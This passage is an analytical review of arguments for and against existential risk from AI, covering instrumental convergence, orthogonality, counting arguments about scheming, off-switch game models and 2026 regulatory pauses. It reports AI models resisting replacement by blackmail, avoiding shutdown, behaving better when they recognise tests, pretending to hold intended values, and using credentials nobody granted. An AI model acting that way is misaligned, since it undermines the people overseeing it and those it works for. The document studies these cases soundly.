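Steven Pinker believes that people who fear an AI takeover have mistaken a human trait for a feature of intelligence. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots exist because of how natural selection shaped the human brain. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that intelligence and the will to power just happen to occur together in humans. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in Scientific American in 2019, writing that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

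This is a plausible account of human ambition, and it answers anyone who thinks a machine will crave power once it is clever enough. But people who fear superintelligent AI mostly rely on instrumental convergence, which treats power as a means to other goals. A machine could seek power without craving it, just as people who take no pleasure in money still earn it to pay the rent.

Grace imagines engineers improving a thermostat until it upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A smaller version of her example shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep the room at 68. At the end of each year there is a 10 percent chance that the owner replaces it with a machine that keeps the room at 72. It can ignore this and do its job, or it can spend the first six months making sure that nobody can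 ever replace it, while the room stays at the wrong temperature. Over *T* years, the expected number of years at 68 degrees is:

- if it ignores the risk: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*T* − 1)
- if it prevents replacement: *T* − 0.5

Over one year, ignoring the risk of replacement is better, giving 1 year at the right temperature against 0.5 for preventing replacement. Over four years, preventing replacement is slightly better, and over 30 years it gives 29.5 years at the right temperature against 9.6. This result does not require the machine to have any feelings about its owner, and its goal does not mention power.

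The machine has this reason to entrench itself only because its goal covers the room's temperature over many years. Grace makes the same point with a timed chess game, where a player who cares most about winning that game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. The reason also disappears if the machine's goal is to keep the room at whatever temperature the owner wants, because it would then lose nothing if the owner chose 72. The instrumental convergence reply therefore applies only to an agent that actually chooses its actions by comparing long-range plans and whose goals are not already bounded by ours.

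LeCun thinks designers would prevent this. In a public exchange with Stuart Russell in 2019 about a robot that fetches coffee, he said that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Pinker makes a similar argument about the superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips, his first example of a preposterous scenario in his open letter to Scott Alexander. According to ArtsJournal, he says a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid" and unlike anything an advanced society would build and put in charge.

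By this stage the debate has moved from evolution to whether developers can specify, or instil through training, every limit that matters. The boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points shows that competent people can leave one out. Its developers could see the mistake on a screen and correct it, but that may be harder with a system that does work nobody fully understands.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Arepo (2026) argues more broadly that writers have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction. Arepo adds that claims of this kind, made before there is evidence, have a poor record. The post opens with a remark by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". The thermostat example partly supports this argument,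 because what the machine should do depends on how far ahead it looks, how its makers worded the goal and the downsides of the attempt, and nobody can infer these from its intelligence alone.

### Whether a wiser machine would share human values

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe that such a system "wouldn't care about our values", for example that killing all humans is wrong. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, developed a similar intuition into one of the few detailed academic arguments on the skeptical side. They reconstruct the case for concern as two premises and a conclusion:

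- The singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: how intelligent a system is puts no limit on what it might aim for.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from such an AI.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving goals someone else supplied. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

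They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. A general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, because people can. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might eventually question whether it was worth doing, so it is doubtful that general intelligence is compatible with every goal. A purely instrumental intelligence avoids this problem but may not be dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go far better than people do but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board.

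To become a threat, a Go machine would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it could bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that such a machine could not also think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that there is no such line. A superintelligent Go player could consider every one of those thoughts. It might even agree that killing everyone would reduce the amount of pleasure in the world, and still do it because it cares only about winning. On this view, a machine can understand a value without being moved by it. Häggström compares it to a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin.

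He also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. A machine that makes paper clips might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paper clips, so it would usually keep its present goal. But a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paper clips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paper clips.

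Müller and Cannon had anticipated part of this, noting that philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can know that an act is right and feel no motivation to do it. Kant thought that such knowledge motivates, and Hume denied it. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on Hume's view needs to argue for it. Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. He thinks intelligence would reliably lead a machine to morality only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If the first has an even chance of being true, and each of the others has an even chance given those before it, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Even if they are all true, the correct morality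 might not favour keeping humans around.

Häggström has the stronger argument about whether a machine *could* understand our values and ignore them, but his explanation works best for a machine with a single, sharply defined goal. People have many vague, conflicting goals, and reflection does change them. A system trained on human writing might be similar, and reflection could then move its values closer to ours or further away. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending orthogonality as a mere possibility and then using it as if it made hostile AI likely. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the thesis establishes more than the "may" in premise 2.

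Müller and Cannon's conclusion is milder than Mitchell's. They accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They also say they could be wrong, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake. Their position is close to accepting premise 5.

### Weak goals and small errors

Grace's objections do not depend on machines being wise. She starts with a utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action that scores best by one fixed measure of outcomes. Almost any goal makes such a system dangerous, because it has a reason to control anything that might affect its score. But perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computing, so every real system falls short of it, and some may fall far short and still be useful. One of Grace's examples is a house-tidying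 robot built from a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways of doing so, because no part of it searches for them.

Buyers want AI that can achieve a given objective without supervision, which favours systems with stronger goals. But if strong maximisers cause unwelcome side effects, buyers have a reason to choose systems with much weaker goals. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

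Another argument for strong goals is that inconsistent preferences put a machine at a disadvantage, so a capable one would fix its own. Grace replies that a fix can fail. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before. Grace expects failed fixes to be rarer than successful ones, but nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is or how much of it a disaster would require.

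The economic part of this objection has weakened since 2022. Grace suggested that, if she was right, demand might be mostly for systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies have since invested heavily in agents that work through long tasks on their own. These agents need not be maximisers. For example, a programming agent that stops once its program passes the tests has a goal that ends within hours.

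Grace's other main objection is that a machine's values may not need to match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most people would not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as the end of everything worthwhile. So a range of values is acceptable, and the question is whether training can produce a machine whose values fall within it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component could ruin the result. If a machine's values omitted boredom, for instance, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

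Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a neural network trained on thousands of photographs almost never does. People could likewise forget boredom when listing human values from memory, but developers don't train today's models from such lists. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that they have no good evidence that AIs trained with something like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, which is their central claim, and that they rely mainly on an analogy to evolution.

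The comparison with faces is persuasive about what a machine can learn, and language models can already describe human values in great detail. But if Häggström is right, a machine could understand our values very well and still act on something else. Grace herself recognises that a machine that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended values until people gave it more freedom, and that its real values could then be almost anything.

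### What counting possible goals can show

A machine that pretends in this way is called a schemer. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed in a report why training might produce one. A machine that behaves well because it has the intended goal must have a fairly specific one, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well during training would help it gain power later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and training seems likely to produce one.

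Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of possible rules that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of them give wrong answers to other sums. A counting argument implies that the network will pick one of these bad rules, but in practice networks learn to add. Larger networks can represent even more bad rules, yet they usually do better on new examples.

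The mistake, in their view, is to treat every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known about the process that chooses among them. A die lands on each face equally often because people made it to do so. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

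| How someone picks the line | Chance that it is longer than a side |
|---|---|
| two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| a random point along a radius, with the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network contains a separate goal that training could set to almost anything. In their view, goals are a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

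Defenders of the counting argument say they did not mean this. According to a comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Evan Hubinger, among others, does not endorse counting rules in this way. Some defenders instead give more weight to the rules that training is more likely to produce. Many more settings of a network's internal numbers correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so this weighting leads to the correct prediction that networks will learn to add.

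A reply under Belrose and Pope's essay points to a more important difference between addition and scheming. If a machine is capable of scheming, every goal fits the training data, because giving the right answers for now is the best way to achieve any of them. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, but a competent schemer would pass. Success on new examples is therefore strong evidence against memorising and much weaker evidence against scheming. The reply also grants that counting shows very little if scheming of this kind is unrealistic for other reasons.

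The coin-collecting agent partly supports the skeptics. Another comment on the essay reports that the agent learned to seek the coin itself once researchers moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training rounds. The network could have learned many odd rules that fitted those rounds, but it learned the intended one. But the researchers had to know which feature to vary, and with a more capable system they might not know.

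*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position in between, which an exchange below it illustrates. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because they are useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours sparing humanity as reliably as evolution favours legs. Counting possible goals gives some reason to be uncertain about which ones a machine will have, but it cannot establish a probability without a theory of what training favours. This applies both to predictions of near-certain doom and to the figure of 0.1 percent.

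### How models behave in tests

When Carlsmith, Belrose and Pope wrote, there was little direct evidence of what capable models do when a goal conflicts with what people want. Developers now test for this and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In May 2025 Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs it threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values.

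A month later Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed someone or leaked secrets to avoid replacement or to protect a goal as ordinary as making American industry more competitive. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Some models wrote that the act was unethical before carrying it out, which counts against the hope that a machine will follow a value it understands.

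Skeptics object that the testers set up the result. Anthropic says in its card that the scenario deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and that the model preferred to plead with decision-makers when it had more options. A language model trained on many thrillers might also just be continuing the obvious plot. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls, and described behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence didn't establish.

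*Agentic Misalignment* reports a result that complicates the idea that the models were only playing a part. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had only been acting out a story, one might expect the reverse. The result doesn't settle the matter, because what a model writes about its situation is not a reliable record of how it reached a decision.

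Good test results are harder to trust when a model can recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that extra training had cut covert rule-breaking by the o3 model from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. The retrained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, reported much better behaviour than in earlier models, but this model also often recognised tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, misbehaviour rose in some tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It also concludes that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss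 of control.

Some evidence comes from ordinary work, where the complaint about artificial scenarios doesn't apply. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, describes a case in which the model needed to log in to finish a small programming task. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found and used credentials that it knew belonged to someone else. The model was pursuing the user's goal and wasn't making a bid for power, but it took access nobody had given it because that access was useful for the job. The same reasoning applies in the thermostat example, though over thirty years instead of a few minutes.

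## The objection that people would stop a dangerous machine in time

Many skeptics reject premise 3 of the core argument because they expect people to notice a dangerous machine and stop it. They include the roughly one-third of Field's respondents who trusted the off switch. Other skeptics dispute premise 4, arguing that even a machine nobody could control would find it very hard to kill everyone.

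Swoboda and colleagues published the fullest analysis of the popular versions of this objection in Ethics and Information Technology in March 2026. They took remarks from interviews, opinion pieces and blogs and rebuilt them as numbered premises. They examine the complaint that the concern is a distraction, a "checkpoints" argument and a "human frailty" argument, and find all three unconvincing. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so their replies need checking as closely as the arguments do.

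### Checkpoints before and after a superintelligence

Pinker gave the shortest version of the checkpoints argument in *Enlightenment Now*. Anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof doomsday computer, he wrote, and the way to deal with the threat is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he was thinking of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

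1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it near weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

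Most people who fear superintelligent AI would accept this conclusion. The 2023 letter asking for a pause was an attempt to use a checkpoint. Premise 3 of the core argument is that people *may fail* to stop a dangerous machine, which could be true even if they have opportunities to do so. A skeptic therefore also has to argue that people would probably take one of these opportunities.

Swoboda and colleagues most doubt that people would stop a dangerous machine at the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a machine could make money on the financial markets, manipulate people through social media, and hack into weapons facilities even if nobody had given it access. It could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

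This reply assumes much of what skeptics dispute. Being much better than people at hacking or persuasion doesn't mean succeeding every time, especially if the defenders have AI tools of their own, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A large model also can't copy itself to just any computer, because it needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity. The reply does establish the narrower point that refusing a machine access to a system is not enough if the machine can break in.

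Swoboda and colleagues' answer about the earliest checkpoint is better because it doesn't rely on extraordinary powers. Refusing to build a dangerous machine works only if developers can recognise that they are about to build one and everyone able to build it agrees not to. They question both conditions because new models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict, tools for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks.

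The number of checkpoints is reassuring only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each has an even chance of stopping a dangerous machine. If they are independent, the machine has a 1 in 32 chance of getting past all of them. But suppose every checkpoint depends on the developers' judgment of whether the machine is safe. If they wrongly believed it was, they would build it, connect it and leave it running, and five checkpoints would protect people no better than one.

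### The machine's dependence on people

Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar made the strongest case for the later checkpoints in a July 2023 essay in Noema. Three of them are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so this side also has interests at stake.

They first argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence is not the deciding factor. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and may have helped kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

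They argue that none of the three routes was open to AI as it stood. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials and chips. A machine that killed its suppliers would survive only if mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation, cable-laying and the logistics between them already ran without human workers. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so full automation would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to reconsider.

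AI also can't physically hunt anyone. It could kill large numbers of people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but Noema points out that giving even a stupid machine that control would be dangerous. As for changing the environment, "data centers do not build themselves", so people decide how much AI infrastructure to build.

This is a powerful objection to predictions of sudden extinction, and it applies even if the machine is very clever. Swoboda and colleagues respond that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. But most of the methods they list, such as trading and persuasion, still rely on people to do the work, so a machine with a billion dollars would still need someone to repair the power station.

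The argument is much weaker against disempowerment. A machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge. People depend on wheat and cattle, so they control where the wheat grows and when the cattle are killed. The dependence may also be temporary. A machine that plans far ahead could cooperate until it no longer needs human labour, and companies already have commercial reasons to automate mines, ports and factories. Each decision to automate would look like a way to cut costs, so people might not notice that they were giving up chances to stop the machine.

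The Noema essay also considers whether a machine could manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons for it. It recommends fighting the AI-assisted scams that already exist and teaching people to recognise manipulation, as firms train staff to spot fraudulent emails. It argues that trying to predict a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete measures. This is sensible advice about where to begin, but if we know of no defence against a stronger manipulator, we have little reason to expect that manipulator to fail.

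In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) try to make the ecological comparison more exact by deriving three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators could help people recognise a checkpoint when they reach it.

### Whether fixing human failings would be enough

The human frailty argument holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with familiar weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and overconfidence. When the extinction statement came out in 2023, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". In the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, slightly shortened, the argument runs:

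1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human failings contribute.
2. So reducing those failings reduces the risk.
3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which an AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues first look for a counterexample to the opening premise. Researchers in different countries might each take a reasonable step, and the danger might arise only when someone combines their results. A defender of the premise can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But that definition is so broad that every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the premise no longer helps identify what to fix.

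They also object that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. Few researchers would have thought to test for deception, for example, if nobody had taken seriously the idea that a machine might mislead its makers. This objection succeeds against the claim that such scenarios need little attention.

The other replies from Swoboda and colleagues are less persuasive. They say that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence. This is true only if the first dangerous system is beyond correction, which many skeptics deny. They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, and point out that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. But that uncertainty also applies to the drastic measures they suggest people might need.

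A more modest version of the argument still holds. Secure computers, careful testing and honest reporting of accidents help protect against careless companies as well as rogue machines, so people can support these measures without settling the dispute about superintelligence.

### The off-switch game

Whether a machine would let people switch it off depends partly on how its makers design it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), co-written by Stuart Russell, studies this with a simple model in which a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

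Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these expected values:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- defer to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best by a margin of 4 because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot leaves its off switch alone without any built-in rule to obey, since being switched off helps it achieve its own goal.

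This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9. If it is certain, both are worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring.

Human error also reduces the incentive. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to people who sometimes choose wrongly. If the robot is 60 percent sure and the human judges correctly with probability *q*, deferring is worth

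0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

Deferring beats the 2 from acting only if *q* is above 0.6. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot favours acting, it should defer only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who is right 90% of the time |
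|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain of its goal therefore has a reason to disable its off switch whenever it expects the human to make mistakes. Sometimes that would be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Disabling the switch becomes a problem when a machine is just as certain of its goal but is mistaken about it.

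Designers also can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that strengthening a system's incentive to accept correction tends to reduce its value.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can remove an AI's incentive to ask before acting. In its example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

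The margin is thin here because little can go wrong. The result changes when the possible loss is a disaster. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9, while deferring to a human who is right only 90 percent of the time has an expected value of about 8.4. A robot that cares about people should be more willing to defer when more is at stake, but only if it has noticed what could go wrong. Neth's more basic worry is that the robot's starting beliefs may be badly mistaken, and that getting them right may be no easier than specifying the correct goal.

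A machine may also know things its user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files but can't see which version of an operating system its user has. The user knows the version but can't tell whether the code is old or new. Old code works on the old version and fails harmlessly on the new one, while new code crashes the old version. If the assistant always waits for permission, the expected payoff for the pair is at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the expected payoff is 1.75. The best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the machine defer less.

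All these models assume a machine whose goal is to help. The thermostat in the earlier example has the goal of keeping the room at 68 degrees whatever its owner prefers, so the owner's decision gives it no information about its goal. The off-switch game therefore describes a design that might make the objection true, but no one has shown that companies build AI this way. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game.

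### Whether a machine would refuse a clear request

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their off switch from being pressed, or to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for existential risk needs the stronger claim that some machines would ignore a request to stop even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe.

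Thorstad argues that a machine that would rather keep working may still prefer to stop once someone asks it to, especially since an urgent request is evidence that something is badly wrong. He compares this to his dog, which prefers to eat revolting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. He acknowledges that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, but says it will not eat him.

This defence of the off switch works for a machine that cares at least a little about people or their wishes. Thorstad says that anyone who assumes a machine wouldn't care has to defend that assumption. That is fair, but it takes the argument back to premise 2, so a skeptic who loses the dispute about the machine's goals can't rely on this defence.

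The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once someone explained how to comply.

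Thorstad reasonably calls this weak evidence that AI would resist during a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, and the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered. But the results count against the claim that we can *always* turn a machine off, since whether the shutdown worked depended on the wording of the request.

Making machines indifferent to shutdown also has a drawback. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between a short game and a long one. In a simple coin-collecting game, these agents choose the short version half the time, however many more coins the long version offers. Companies would hesitate to accept such a loss of performance if their competitors didn't, so it matters whether the danger is real.

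### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Some skeptics accept that people could lose control of AI but doubt that everyone would die. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction would not be easy to bring about. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, far more than lived in some whole regions of the world during the ice ages.

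The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that humans would lose control first and extinction could come at any time afterwards. An AI that ruled the world could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. If humans never regained control, the AI would have billions of years to cause their extinction.

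That is a good answer to anyone who pictures a single attack that has to succeed at once. But it assumes that people have already lost control for good, which makes premise 4 easier to defend and premise 3 harder. It also assumes that the machine would still aim to kill everyone after it had won and people no longer threatened it. Vermeer's objection does not address permanent disempowerment, which is an existential outcome even if nobody dies.

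Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who ask "but how?" They separate disasters in which someone intends to kill from those in which nobody does, then divide the intentional ones by whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing. Only one of these five routes requires an AI that intends to kill, so doubting that machines will turn hostile leaves the other four open. But the taxonomy also includes futures in which almost all humans die and some survive, and Vermeer argues that the survivors matter.

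### Delays and restrictions in 2026

When Swoboda and colleagues noted that no laboratory had paused in 2023, they saw no good reason to expect companies to act responsibly when far more was at stake. Governments and companies have since intervened several times:

- On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company had to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. According to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way round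 Fable 5's safeguards. Digital Policy Alert records that the department lifted the order on 30 June.
- Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports.
- In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that a week later it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.
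- On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the delay could grow in January if progress was too slow.

These cases support the skeptics more than the record of 2023 did. Two leading companies held back products despite fierce competition. OpenAI's pause resembles what Schmidt had predicted, since people noticed that machines were misbehaving and stopped work on stronger ones.

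But the misbehaviour was visible, and a machine that hid its aims would be a harder test. The company delays were meant to allow time for better safeguards before work continued. The June order came after the models were in use, and lasted 18 days. The government has no settled procedure either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework the government finalised in August for testing the most advanced models is voluntary and remains unpublished. Anthropic itself has urged federal pauses in training, which suggests it doesn't think voluntary delays are enough.

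Forecasters expect firmer action, but not necessarily soon. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey run from 19 May to 10 June, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of this happening by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The June order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Even a restriction that did count would come late for the danger in the core argument, because a company's staff may have been using a model for months before it is ready for release. A pause in training, like OpenAI's, comes earlier, before the stronger machine exists.

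## The objection that the concern is a distraction and serves the industry

Someone can make this objection without disputing any claim about superintelligent machines. It targets premise 5 of the core argument, that the matter deserves serious attention now, and usually combines two claims. The first is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The second is that people in the AI industry talk about extinction because it brings them publicity, investment or favourable regulation. Either claim could be true without the other, since a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

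### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argues that the concern is a distraction and that it serves the industry. Swoboda and colleagues report that in June 2023 she called talk of an existential threat a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Her institute studies, among other things, the industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. She told TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

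The same month, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other people out.

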